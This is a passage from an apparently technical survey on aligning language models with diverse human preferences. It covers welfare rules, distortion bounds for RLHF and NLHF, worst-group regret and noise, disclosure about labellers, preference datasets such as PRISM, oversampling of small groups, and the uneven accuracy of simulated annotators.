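Model 1 scores highest on the average, model 2 on the weighted product, and model 3 on max-min. The argument for the average is that it counts a gain equally whoever receives it, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on learning from people whose preferences differ, defends it as the consequence of widely accepted axioms. The obvious objection is that the average ranks model 1 first, although that model serves most people very well and leaves the minority with almost nothing.

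Max-min rules that out, but it strangely chooses model 3 over model 2, which takes 0.08 from four fifths of the population to give 0.01 to the other fifth. Very few members of the family rank model 3 above model 2. Model 2 scores highest for every $\rho$ from about 0.1 down to about −57, so a developer can give strong priority to the worst-off group without using max-min. Ding and colleagues also prove that, if a single option is best for the worst-off, a low enough $\rho$ selects it whatever positive weights the developer chose.

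These rules also need information that comparisons do not contain. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to all of a group's utilities leaves its choices unchanged, but it can change which model wins. If both groups' utilities rise by 0.5, the weighted product picks model 1. If only the minority's utilities rise by 0.6, max-min also picks model 1. A group that finds every answer tolerable and a group that finds every answer offensive could give identical labels, but applying max-min requires knowing which group is which. Zhong and colleagues assume a starting level for the utilities and acknowledge that a different level could lead to a different policy.

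The average avoids this problem but depends on the scale of each group's utilities. If the minority's utilities were three times as large, the average would pick model 2. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the weighted product does not depend on scale, because multiplying one group's utilities by a constant multiplies every model's score by the same factor.

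Pooling the labels from different groups may make it impossible to apply whichever rule the developer chooses. Zhong and colleagues imagine that half the population gets utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 from answers A, B and C, while the other half gets 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair of answers splits the pooled labels evenly, so pooled training cannot distinguish the compromise, B, from the two extremes. A developer who recorded which group each label came from could fit a reward model to each group and then pick B by the max-min or product rule. Averaging would not favor B, since all three answers average 0.5. Max-min would not favor B over choosing A or C at random with equal probability, which also gives each group 0.5 on average. Zhong and colleagues exclude that option by considering only models that always answer a prompt the same way.

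### Maximum equal approval

Approval ratings supply some of the missing information because people rate each answer on its own, not only against an alternative. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) uses them to define a criterion called maximum equal approval. On a controversial question, the model should give the answer that an equal percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible.

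Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the definition precise. Let $s_1(x,y)$ and $s_2(x,y)$ be the two sides' approval of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Pareto frontier $\mathcal{P}(x)$ contains the answers that no other answer improves on for one side without lowering the other side's approval. The criterion picks the most balanced answer on the frontier:

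$$y^* = \arg\min_{y\in\mathcal{P}(x)} \big|s_1(x,y)-s_2(x,y)\big|$$

Without the restriction to the frontier, an answer that everybody hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. Among the three models in the table, the criterion selects model 3, as max-min does, and the two always give the same result when some point on the frontier has equal approval. Neither depends on how many people are on each side. Stray and colleagues mention that one could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size.

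They then tested whether such answers exist. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, using a scale from 0 (strongly disagree with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strongly agree). The answers included the default answers of five AI models, answers GPT-5.4 wrote to argue for one side, and balanced answers it wrote with a short paragraph for each side.

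| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| A paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, each side's approval was less than 10% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that agreed with that side. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is encouraging, though 0.60 is closer to neutral (0.5) than to "agree" (0.75).

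The averages also hide some hard cases. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one-sided answer. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. A developer can apply the criterion only after identifying the sides, and these are easier to identify on abortion than on prose style.

### How much people care

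In the Pell Grant example, comparisons hid how much the information mattered to low-income students. People with stronger preferences do choose more consistently under Bradley-Terry, which leaves a trace of strength in the labels, but pooling destroys much of that trace. Consider two populations choosing between answers A and B:

- Everyone prefers A by 0.08 points of reward.
- 80% of people prefer A by 0.6 points, and 20% prefer B by 4 points.

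A wins 52% of the comparisons in both populations, but on average A is better by 0.08 points in one population and B is better by 0.32 points in the other. This happens because the logistic function flattens out. A person with a preference of 4 points chooses the option they prefer 98% of the time, so doubling the preference barely changes the labels. Halpern and colleagues show that the same problem arises with any curve that is not a straight line.

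Collecting more labels from the same people can help even where adding new people does not. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of people in the population. A developer could then pursue any welfare rule. This is another reason to record who gave each label, even if the person's demographic group is unknown.

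Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility the missing information can cost. They adapted a concept from voting theory called distortion:

$$\text{Distortion} = \frac{\text{average utility of the best permitted model}}{\text{average utility of the model that training produces}}$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. A method's distortion is the worst value over all possible populations. Their analysis takes one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited comparisons. Every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa[u(y_1)-u(y_2)])$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably choices follow utility. (The papers write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, but here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.)

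If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$f(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

The formula gives 1.08 for $\kappa = 1$, 2.53 for $\kappa = 5$ and 5.00 for $\kappa = 10$. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how strong the preferences are. The formula is the slope of the choice curve at zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible gap, so it measures how far the curve is from a straight line.

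The proof of the bound uses a population in which a minority has an intense preference. Suppose $\kappa = 5$ and 1% of people get utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 99% get nothing from the special answer and about 0.004 from each of the others. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no method can find the special answer except by luck, although its average utility is 2.53 times that of any other answer.

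Gölz and colleagues then compared training methods, including Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). NLHF uses no reward model and searches for a language model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model.

| Method | Permitted models | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | Any, or only those within a KL limit | $f(\kappa)$, the best possible |
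| RLHF or DPO | Any | At least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large; at most of order $\kappa^2$ |
| RLHF or DPO | Only those within a KL limit | Grows exponentially with $\kappa$ |

The exponential result comes from an example with three answers, shown here with $\kappa = 5$. A majority of 97.5% gets utility 1 from answer C, 0.2 from A and 0 from B, while the other 2.5% gets 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Almost all the comparisons in the data involve C. The minority chooses B over C so reliably that B beats C 3.1% of the time, while A beats C only 3.0% of the time. The reward model therefore scores B above A.

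Now suppose that the starting model almost never produces C and the KL limit stops it from learning to. Training then favours B over A, and the majority suffers because of how training handles an intense minority. Average utility is 0.025, when A would have given 0.195, so the distortion is 7.8. With $\kappa = 10$, a minority of 0.016% is enough to produce a distortion above 600.

The example depends on comparing answers that the model would hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting model itself, and Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) answered this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the compared answers, and let $B$ be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For RLHF with bounded rewards, they prove that distortion is of order $\kappa B$, up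 to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of KL strengths. If $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the same, distortion is of order $\kappa$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In their lay summary, they describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

Both results hold, because the exponential case arises only when $\mu$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are severely mismatched. The size of the mismatch depends partly on data selection. Developers who label answers from the model they are about to tune keep $\mu$ close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Those who reuse public pairs from other models may not, and filtering the pairs changes $\mu$ again.

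The reply's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The word "utilitarian" matters because low distortion protects average utility but not the minority's. If models 1, 2 and 3 were the only options, model 1 would have a distortion of exactly 1 while giving the minority a utility of 0.20.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove a separate guarantee for each group. Their method, GLHF, learns a model that can answer different groups differently. They measure a group's distortion by comparing its utility with the most that any fixed mix of answers could give it. As the number of comparisons grows, every group's distortion bound approaches $f(\kappa)$, even if the groups overlap and each person gives only one comparison. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit permits, the group's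 distortion approaches 1.

The guarantee requires the developer to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, in training and in use. It also requires everyone to have the same $\kappa$. The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of labellers in the group, so protecting a small group takes a large total sample or oversampling of that group.

In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF. Both are far from the worst case. But GLHF benefits from people being able to drink different coffees, and it helps much less when everyone has to get the same answer.

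### Loss, welfare and regret

Developers can't observe utilities, so they usually measure a proxy, such as the loss on each group's preference pairs. GR-DPO, for example, minimises worst-group loss. This can prioritise the wrong group, because some groups have high loss under any model.

Suppose members of a group prefer A with probability $p$, and the model predicts $q$. The group's average loss splits into two parts:

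$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; \underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{\text{lowest possible loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{regret}}$$

The lowest possible loss depends only on how consistent the group's labels are, and no training can reduce it. The regret is the extra loss the group has because the model is not the best one for it. In the following example, each group labels its own prompts.

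| | Probability of preferring A | Model's prediction | Loss | Lowest possible loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent group | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Inconsistent group | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

The inconsistent group has the highest loss, even though the model already predicts its choices as well as possible. A method that minimises worst-group loss would concentrate on that group, where it can't improve predictions, and neglect the group that it could help. A method that minimises the largest regret would concentrate on the second group instead.

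Brodkey and colleagues apply the same principle to utility by judging each group against its own best outcome. This can lead to different choices from max-min. Among models 1 to 3, the best available utility is 0.90 for the majority and 0.61 for the minority. Model 1 leaves the minority 0.41 short of its best, model 2 leaves the majority 0.20 short, and model 3 leaves the majority 0.28 short. Minimising the largest shortfall, or regret, therefore means choosing model 2, which seems to me the more sensible choice.

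Regret also has limitations. To estimate it, a developer has to train a separate model on each group's pairs, and a small group may have too few pairs to show what its best model would be. Inconsistent labels may also come from disagreement within the group. If 60% of its members always want A and 40% always want B, the group's regret is zero in the example above, even though the 40% are poorly served. And if a model writes badly in some language, speakers of that language may have low regret only because all the answers available to them are poor.

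### How noise creates a worst group

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three ways of combining group scores. Suppose a reward model predicts the choices of an 80% majority with 75% accuracy and those of a 20% minority with 50% accuracy. Counting every test pair equally gives 70%, counting every group equally gives 62.5%, and reporting only the worst group gives 50%. The worst group's score is the most informative about minorities, but even with the right measure it is hard to estimate, because it is the most affected by chance.

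Take ten groups with 100 test pairs each, and suppose that the model's true accuracy is 70% for all of them. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

On average, the lowest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard errors below the true value, or about 63%, and the highest is about 77%. The developer would see a gap of about 14 points between groups that the model serves equally well. With 100 groups, the expected minimum drops to about 58%, so dividing people more finely makes the model look less fair even if nothing else changes. Raising the expected minimum for ten groups to 68% takes about 1,250 test pairs per group.

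When groups differ in size, the smallest have the noisiest scores, so they are the most likely to come out worst or best by chance.

The same effect can make a useless remedy look successful. If the developer gives extra weight to the group that scored 63% and then tests that group on fresh pairs, the group's expected score is 70% even if the extra weight did nothing. To avoid this, the developer can test the old and new models on the same fresh pairs.

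Noise may also explain the 9.6-point gap that PA-RLHF left between groups in Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation. If the true accuracy were 68% for all three groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points in a test set that small.

A developer can get an unbiased score for the worst group by splitting the test pairs in half, finding the group with the lowest score on one half, and measuring that group's score on the other. In the example with ten equal groups, this second score would average 70%. But each half has fewer pairs, so the developer is more likely to pick the wrong group when one really is worse off.

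## Choosing whom to ask, which answers to show and how to draw the groups

A preference group can influence a model only if the developer asks some of its members. Outsiders can check this only if someone recorded and published who answered. Developers said a fair amount about their labellers up to 2022 but have said much less since.

### What developers disclose about their labellers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a forerunner of InstructGPT, argued that a model's labellers should include members of the groups it affects, especially on tasks where people might disagree. OpenAI surveyed 21 of the labellers who compared summaries for the paper. Those surveyed had a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

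InstructGPT's contractors were a different mix. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed about their preference data, reports that about 53% of them were Southeast Asian and 17% American, three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. OpenAI had screened them for sensitivity to other groups' preferences, but a young graduate labelling on behalf of a pensioner is still guessing. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts were skewed too, because the customers who wrote them came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees and favoured those employees' networks.

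For its early models, Anthropic mainly hired Americans through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and selected the most prolific workers. About 68% were White, 80% were 45 or younger, and over 70% had a degree. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that the annotators for one Anthropic model were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. This is better than a convenience sample, but it leaves out most of the world's population.

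Less is public about the labellers of later models. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. He found nothing about OpenAI's labellers from GPT-4 onwards. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says only that several "data work platforms" engage and manage the workers. Google says it considers gender, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but not whether these include preference data. For these models, outsiders can't tell how many people supplied labels, where they lived or which preference groups they belonged to, and the developer may not know either if a platform recruited them.

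### Asking the public

Companies have been more open about consulting the public on how their models should behave. In one exercise with Anthropic, about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, proposed rules for an AI system and voted on each other's proposals. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) report in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which led to a "constitution" of 75 principles. Chalkidis thinks this exercise is the most likely source of a principle on disability rights that Anthropic later added to Claude's own constitution. But each statement received only about 34 votes on average, so a group making up 5% of the population would have cast fewer than two of them.

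OpenAI has consulted people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its early pilot studies, with around 1,000 people, did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third of the participants were in the US, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

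An average of 80% could hide a minority that the Model Spec serves badly. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. After an internal review that also weighed safety policy and practical constraints, it adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. The exercise therefore gave the public some influence over the rules, but gave less to people with unusual views.

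Who counts as "the public" also depends on how a developer finds people. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, an account of a workshop that August, distinguishes users, people who take part in studies or polls, and anyone who wants to report a problem. Records of real use show what people do with a model, but not why they did it or what happened next. Researchers can ask about this in studies, but only in artificial settings and only of people who sign up. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to \$10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the workshop's participants were unsure how this affects who takes part. InstructGPT's training data came from two of these groups, customers and paid labellers.

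### Datasets that record who answered

Researchers who study minority preferences mostly rely on four public datasets. Two record people's choices between AI answers: PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) and Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*; a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*). The other two reuse opinion polls: OpinionQA (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*) and GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus and colleagues).

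| Dataset | Who answered | What they answered | How they were found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Ratings of 68,371 AI answers in 8,011 conversations | Crowdwork site Prolific, with US and UK samples of about 300 each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English | Data-labelling platform; 2,215 people form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |
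| OpinionQA | Americans, in 60 demographic groups | 1,498 questions from 15 polls | Pew Research's American Trends Panel |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Poll respondents in many countries | 2,556 questions | Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey |

PRISM's 75 countries are where its participants were born. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which reanalyses data from 1,396 of them, counts only 35 countries of residence. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, with little coverage of the Global South. PRISM is still valuable because it links every rating to a person and a detailed survey. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, notes that few datasets have the features such work needs.

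Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how the choice of whom to ask affects everyone else. They drew panels of people from the US sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the whole population and particular groups. Smaller panels were more likely to choose badly. Panels of 100 men generally chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by panels of 100 people from the full sample. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White people chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but non-White people less well, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panels.

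In the same data, no one model suited everybody. Participants saw up to four models' answers to their opening prompt, and no model had more than a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite. Rankings also varied by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Some of this variation is probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people ranked the top ten models quite differently.

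The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn an individual's preferences. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see where they disagree. Community Alignment's annotators earned between \$28 and \$90 an hour, depending on country and education, while PRISM paid £9.

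OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA contain survey answers instead of preference pairs. To estimate a population's opinions on a question $q$, Santurkar and colleagues add up the answers with a weight for each respondent:

$$D_H(q) = \sum_{h\in H} w_h\,F(h,q), \qquad \sum_{h \in H} w_h = 1$$

$F(h,q)$ is the option that respondent $h$ chose, and the weight $w_h$ is larger for people from groups that the poll reached too rarely. A score that equals 1 for a perfect match measures how closely the opinions of nine language models match these opinions. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.774 for liberals. The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721, so it matched both groups less well, and very conservative Americans worse than liberals. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. These models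 date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are no guide to how current models would score.

Durmus and colleagues made a similar comparison across countries and found that an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring the answers closer to Russian opinion. Asking the model how a Russian would answer generally did, but sometimes produced a caricature. For example, when asked this way, the model gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, an answer that about 31% of Russians chose.

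GlobalOpinionQA averages the answers from each country, so it can't show whether a model serves minorities within a country. Both datasets also measure which opinions people hold, which may differ from the answers they want from a model. In Stray and colleagues' study of political neutrality, people approved of balanced answers almost as much as of answers that took their side.

### When every answer on offer expresses the same values

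Even well-chosen people can express a preference only if the answers they compare differ on it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular, people's choices between them can't show who wanted a religious one.

The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. Suppose group $u$'s reward for an answer is $b(y) + a_u v(y)$, where $b(y)$ is a quality that everyone values equally, $v(y)$ is how religious the answer is, and $a_u$ is how much the group likes that. Its members then choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

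$$p_u = \sigma\big(b(y_1)-b(y_2) + a_u\,[v(y_1)-v(y_2)]\big)$$

If the two answers are equally religious, $a_u$ drops out, and every group gives the same labels on average. Collecting more labels, or asking more religious people, then does not help estimate $a_u$. If the answers differ slightly, each label provides a little information about $a_u$, in proportion to $p_u(1-p_u)[v(y_1)-v(y_2)]^2$. When preferences are weak, pairs that differ a tenth as much therefore require about a hundred times as many labels.

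Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For each prompt, participants chose among a balanced answer, two answers that leaned opposite ways on some value, and a default answer from the model Llama-3.3-70B. Most prompts varied one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People's choices centred on the balanced answers, but in every country a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values.

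The models were far more alike. When 21 of them answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling one model several times or by sampling several models. With four samples from one model, at least one answer expressed traditional values only 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

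Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. In practice, they ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although they named neither dimension in the instruction.

To test whether models learn more from varied answers, they collected three sets of candidate answers to the prompts in PRISM: repeated samples from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama-3.3-70B. A judge model based on GPT-4o then labelled pairs of answers as if it were a person who always preferred one particular value. After fine-tuning on either of the first two sets, models expressed that value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, which is close to chance. After fine-tuning on the third,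 they did so about 70 to 90% of the time, so one model with a suitable instruction produced better candidates than 21 models without it.

The experiment shows that varied candidates make a preference learnable, but the simulated labellers were much more consistent than real people. The judge was also only 86% accurate on one dimension and 78% on the other. A model can only write answers for values it recognises, so a minority whose preferences it cannot express would still be missing from the candidates.

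Asking people to compare unusual answers may also reduce the trained model's utility. Oko and colleagues' bound on lost utility grows with the mismatch between the answers people compare and those the model normally gives. Community Alignment limits this mismatch somewhat by including a default Llama answer alongside three varied ones at the start of each conversation. OpenAI's public consultation used a similar mix of three answers covering different opinions and one from GPT-4o.

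### How many people to ask from a small group

A proportional sample gives each group the same share of respondents as it has of the population. In a sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 5% of the population has 50 members. If $p$ is the share of the group that prefers answer A and $n$ is the number of members asked, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

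With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 50$, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the developer could not tell an evenly split group from one in which 60% want A. A margin of 5 points requires about 385 people from the group, and a proportional sample would need 7,700 people in total to include that many. In PRISM's US sample, a 5% group would have about 15 members and a margin of 25 points. By collecting more labels from the same 15 people, the developer would learn more about their preferences, but not about those of the rest of the group.

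Oversampling the small group is cheaper. The developer recruits 385 people from that group and 615 from the rest of the population, then weights each person by their group's population share divided by its sample share. Members of the small group get a weight of $0.05/0.385 = 0.13$, and everyone else gets $0.95/0.615 = 1.54$.

| Sample of 1,000 | Small group's margin | Everyone else's margin | Whole population's margin |
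|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 50 and 950 | 13.9 points | 3.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Oversampled: 385 and 615 | 5.0 points | 4.0 points | 3.8 points |

Oversampling makes the small group's estimate almost three times as precise, while the other estimates become only slightly worse. This seems worthwhile for anyone who wants to know what the group prefers. But the weights return the group to 5% of the total. If the developer applies them in pooled training, the minority has no more influence than before, although the model learns its preferences from more examples. Without the weights, the group has 38.5% of the influence, but only because of the sample size, not because anyone judged that share to be fair. It is better to choose the group's sample size for precision and set its training weight separately.

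Developers can also use weights to correct a sample that already exists. Sana and colleagues tried this on PRISM with a method borrowed from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by a lottery with demographic quotas. They set quotas for US adults on seven attributes, including religion and education, and the largest panel that could meet them had 145 of PRISM's 1,394 raters. They then compared two ways of using the lottery. One trains only on the pairs from a single panel $S$, and the other trains on everyone's pairs and weights each person by $s_i$, their chance of being picked:

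$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{panel}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i\in S} L_i(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_i s_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

$L_i(\theta)$ is the average DPO loss over person $i$'s pairs, so someone who labelled many pairs counts no more than someone who labelled a few. Person $i$ appears in the panel with probability $s_i$, so averaging the panel loss over all possible lottery draws gives the weighted loss.

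Sana and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in each way and had GPT-5.2 judge which answers best followed the 75 principles from the American public. Against a model trained on all the pairs without weights, the panel-trained model won 61.8% of the time and the weighted model won 52.0%. Both methods represent the population equally well on average, so representativeness can't explain the difference. The panel had only a tenth as many pairs, so training repeated each one about ten times as often, but the panel-trained model still did better when they shortened its training. The result may be partly luck, since they trained on a single panel, and only 56 of its 145 members were in the US.

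The test also measured agreement with principles that a representative sample of the public had produced, not how well the model served minorities. Representative sampling corrects for who happens to sign up, but it still gives each group only its share of the population, so a 5% group would have about seven members on such a panel.

### Whether demographic labels identify preference groups

Quotas and oversampling require groups that a developer can identify before annotation begins, usually by age, gender, ethnicity or country. Both methods help a minority preference group only if these characteristics predict preferences, and the evidence suggests that they predict individual judgements weakly.

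*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) examines ten datasets of people's subjective judgements of texts. Annotators' personal characteristics explained 1.4% to 10.6% of the variation in their answers. Such characteristics explained over 70% in a US election survey, so their usefulness depends heavily on the question. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similarly weak effects in three datasets of offensiveness judgements. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was 63% to 71%.

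*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring something about an individual from a group average. It compares models given annotators' real demographic groups with models given randomly assigned ones. After correction for multiple testing, the two differed significantly for only 4 of 20 groups, and for each of those 4 in at most 2 of 12 test runs.

For example, suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group prefer answer A. A developer who assumes that everyone shares their group's majority view will be wrong about 40% of people. Group membership explains only 4% of the variation, and members of the same group agree 4 percentage points more often than members of different groups. These figures are close to what Wang and colleagues found.

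Yet the two groups' averages differ by 20 points, which is a large gap when judging whether a model serves both groups equally well. When one group is small, an even larger gap can explain little of the variation. For example, if the minority is 5% of the population, and 60% of the majority but only 20% of the minority prefer A, group membership explains just 3% of the variation. A developer who dropped the group label because it predicted so little would miss a 40-point difference.

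Wang and colleagues make a related argument for keeping demographic labels. They describe each person's judgement as the sum of a baseline for the text, a shift associated with the person's demographics, and an individual remainder. Averaging over a group of $n$ people divides the variance of the remainder by $n$ but leaves the demographic shift intact, which makes the shift easier to see in a group than in a person. When they gave language models the annotators' demographics, accuracy for individuals barely changed, at about 0.59, but the mean squared error in predicting a group's average judgement fell from 0.263 to between 0.230 and 0.235. The gain is modest, and the judgements were about offensiveness, so it may not carry over to preferences between two helpful answers.

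Demographic labels therefore seem more useful for checking a model than for deciding what it should say to a particular person. Wu and Bodhwani similarly consider these labels most defensible for defining and auditing a reference population, and warn against assuming that a group has one standard viewpoint. Even audits lack data when groups are narrow. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) notes that PRISM has no non-binary participants who are Black or aged 55 or over, so it contains no evidence about what such people prefer.

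Asking people directly about their preferences is also not enough. In PRISM, the values participants stated in a survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. A developer who wants to know which people share preferences has to look at their choices, which requires a record of who made each one.

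## Dividing a limited labelling budget between people

Developers can rarely afford human labels for every comparison they want to train on. They can have people label some comparisons and use an AI simulator for the rest. The simulator is a language model that reads a description of a person and predicts which answer that person would choose. Simulators predict some people's choices less accurately than others', so how a developer divides the human labels among people affects whose preferences the training data records correctly.

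### Uneven accuracy of simulated labels

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models judge how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared each model's predicted spread of ratings with the real spread in each demographic group, using a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match. When given no description of the annotator, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. The average score was higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The gap between men and women was below 0.01.

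Telling instruction-tuned models whom to imitate had little effect on average, but it moved their judgements closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most of all on offensiveness. One comment illustrates how a description can produce a caricature of a group. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model told to judge as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all".

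Other evidence is less clear. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found generally no accuracy gap between dominant and minoritised groups, with a few exceptions, such as politeness ratings by people without a high school diploma. It measured average rating error, which may not reveal that a simulator has misjudged how much opinion varies within a group. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, reports demographic misalignment across models and tasks, but in one dataset different models aligned most closely with different groups. None of these studies tested choices between two AI answers. A developer therefore has reason to expect uneven accuracy, but can't assume in advance which groups the simulator will predict badly.

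### Choosing comparisons and choosing people

Active learning uses a model's current predictions to decide which examples to label next. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) applied it to DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. In each round, the current model writes two answers to each of a large batch of prompts, and the method sends the 128 pairs with the largest gap between the two answers' DPO rewards for labelling. The model's predictions are most confident for these pairs, and DPO updates the model most when a label contradicts a confident prediction. A variant first picks the prompts for which the model's output is most uncertain.

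After 256 labels on a film-review task, the tuned model beat the model it was tuned from 82% of the time, compared with 76% when the pairs were chosen at random. GPT-4 provided every label using one written set of criteria, so the experiment had no groups with different preferences.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, look for uncertainty instead. Their method, BAL-PM, trains $K$ small preference models on the same labels and scores each unlabelled pair by how much they disagree:

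$$\text{Disagreement} = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

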